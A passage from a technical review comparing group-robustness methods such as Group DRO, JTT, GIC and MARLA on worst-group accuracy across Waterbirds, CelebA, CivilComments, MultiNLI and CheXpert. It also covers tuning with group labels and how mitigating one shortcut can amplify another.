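On Colored MNIST the true ceiling is 75%, because a model's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its worst-case accuracy over all flip probabilities. Group DRO scores 5.2 points below that ceiling. GIC with mixing, which does not use annotated training groups, scores 2.4 points higher than Group DRO but still below the ceiling. EIIL scores lower than Group DRO, but its results have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the two may be equally good.

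*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. It includes the CheXpert X-rays, where the task is to detect abnormalities and the groups involve race and gender.

| Dataset (worst-group accuracy, %) | ERM | Group DRO | Best with group labels for tuning only | Best with no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
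| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 (MARLA) | 91.0 (DPE) |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 88.9 | 89.4 (GIC) | 82.8 (MARLA) |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 69.9 | 72.9 (MARLA) | 71.6 (MARLA) |
| MultiNLI | 69.5 | 77.7 | 73.4 (AFR) | 69.7 (MARLA) |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.5 | 75.2 (MARLA) | 75.8 (DFR) |

(The published table has Group DRO's 77.7 under CivilComments and its 69.9 under MultiNLI. The two are almost certainly swapped, since 77.7 is the MultiNLI result of Sagawa and colleagues.)

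MultiNLI is the only dataset where group DRO clearly beats every method that lacks group labels for the training data. Differences of a point or two on the other datasets mean little, because many of the figures come from separate papers. ERM's score on Waterbirds, for example, ranges from 60.0% to 69.1% across the papers discussed here. Group DRO also isn't always the best use of the labels. DFR, which keeps an ERM network and retrains its last layer, reached 92.9% on Waterbirds when it used group-labelled validation data for the retraining.

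MARLA, a method proposed by Gourabathina and colleagues, shows how a model with less information than the oracle can perform about as well. It starts from an ERM network and gives more weight to held-out examples where the network assigns a low probability to the true label. It then finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these examples vary most, and learns a correction to the output along those directions alone. With 32 directions and two classes, the correction has only 64 parameters, so it has little capacity to memorise a rare group. When the researchers let the whole final layer change instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert.

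Inferred groups may also match the cue a network uses better than annotations do. On CelebA, most of GIC's errors were short-haired women it grouped with men. Han and Zou argue that this helps when the training procedure blends images. Blending a blond woman with a long-haired blond man keeps the long hair that the network associates with women, while blending her with a short-haired person breaks the association. The argument is plausible, but GIC leads LISA by only 0.1 points on CelebA, which is far too little to confirm it. The same errors harm methods that resample the groups, because they add more blond women to a group meant for blond men.

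Annotated groups can be poorly chosen. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and adding four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups when combined with the label. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when given gender and 37.8% for ERM. The imprecise groups lowered the oracle's accuracy by about eight points, but it kept most of its advantage over ERM.

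Leaving the label out of the group definition does more damage. Gourabathina and colleagues used groups based only on age and sex on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome. Only 3.6% of the patients died, so a model can score well on these groups by predicting that nearly everyone survives. ERM scored 93.3% on the worst group and Group DRO scored 90.8%, which makes the oracle seem harmful, but in a fuller evaluation ERM detected just 2.3% of the deaths. When the groups also included the outcome, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 1.3%.

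### Group labels in tuning

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings. Han and Zou mark EIIL, GIC and two similar methods, JTT and CnC, as requiring no group labels, but state that all four use worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set to tune settings or decide when to stop training. AFR, another method in the 2026 comparison, does the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* would count this as oracle selection.

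JTT trains an ordinary model briefly, treats that model's errors as the minority group, and trains again with more weight on them. The length of the first stage is critical. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, an ERM model classified only 7.1% of its worst group correctly after one pass over the training data. After full training it classified 100% of that group correctly, so no errors remained to identify the group. After one pass, however, the model misclassified about 660 training images. Only 240 images have an unusual background, so most of the errors must have come from the common groups.

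| Dataset | ERM (%) | JTT tuned with group labels (%) | JTT tuned without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 81.1 | 48.3 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 72.6 | 65.1 |

When Gourabathina and colleagues chose JTT's settings without group labels, using accuracy on the worst class, JTT scored below ERM on three of the four datasets. The difference from JTT's results with group labels is not all due to tuning, because those figures come from JTT's original paper and the others from new runs. MARLA depended less on the labels, and without them it lost 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.2 on CelebA and 1.3 on CivilComments.

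Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they had an advantage because their Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, is balanced. They expect tuning on a skewed validation set to be noisier and more difficult.

### Attributes without labels

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy across environments only if the distribution of images within each group stays the same. The bound can fail if a new environment includes waterbirds in a desert, which belong to none of the four groups. It can also fail if a second, unlabelled misleading cue becomes more or less common within a group.

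Gourabathina and colleagues trained Group DRO on CivilComments with labels for one identity at a time and tested it on all eight. Worst-group accuracy was 66.7% with labels for mentions of Black people, 63.3% for Muslims and 62.9% for LGBTQ people, while ERM scored 48.0%. Partial labels helped considerably, probably because the network makes similar mistakes about different identities. MARLA used the same labels only for tuning and scored between 65.2% and 66.8%, but it had ten trial settings, compared with one for Group DRO.

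The same researchers prove that omitting a group can be harmful. Any set of at least two groups contains one whose omission has at least one of two effects. Either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal Group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't establish how large the harm is or how often it occurs.

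In their simulation, two spurious features predict the label in one direction in the known groups and in the opposite direction in an unknown group. Group DRO was between 6 and 40 points less accurate than ERM on the unknown group, depending on the number and size of the groups. However, Group DRO gave that group's examples no weight in training, while ERM learned from them. On Waterbirds, images where an unlabelled cue misleads would fall within the four groups, so Group DRO would still train on them.

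A calculation for this more typical case shows that the damage can be severe even so. Suppose that a second attribute, such as a watermark, also matches the label in 95% of training images, independently of the background given the label. Let the bird's appearance contribute normally distributed log-odds in favour of the correct label, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so that appearance alone gives 84.1% accuracy. A model that uses an attribute adds or subtracts $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. Its accuracy in each case is

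$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2 + s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $s_i$ is $+1$ if attribute $i$ matches the label and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is $\ln 19$ for an attribute the model uses and 0 for one it ignores. With unlimited data and labels for the background alone, Group DRO's solution is the model that ignores the background and still uses the watermark.

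| Background | Watermark | ERM, uses both (%) | Group DRO, ignores background (%) | Ignores both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Over 99.9 | 99.3 | 84.1 |
| Contradicts | Matches | 84.1 | 99.3 | 84.1 |
| Matches | Contradicts | 84.1 | 31.8 | 84.1 |
| Contradicts | Contradicts | 2.6 | 31.8 | 84.1 |

The oracle raises worst-group accuracy on the four labelled groups from 80% to 96%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark is misleading falls from 84.1% to 31.8%. The oracle relies on the watermark exactly as much as the ERM model does. In the ERM model, the background happened to cancel the watermark's influence on those images, but in the oracle the background no longer has any influence, so it can't do this.

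*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect after the paper. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models' use of shortcuts, identifies measuring how coexisting shortcuts influence each other as an open problem.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of the pattern for a linear model. In that setting, the researcher has no group labels and instead edits training images, for example by replacing backgrounds or watermarks, to make the model ignore them. As the edits cover more shortcuts, worst-group accuracy never falls, but accuracy on individual groups can. Likewise, in the table above, the lowest figure rises from 2.6% to 31.8% to 84.1%, while the third row falls and then recovers. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in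 deep networks on synthetic and real images.

The opposite mistake is to treat a genuine feature as a shortcut. In Alavi's setting, an automatic check filters for edits that leave the label unchanged, but it sometimes accepts one that changes the label. If the training data contain no noise, a single such error can make the model ignore the feature that determines the label.
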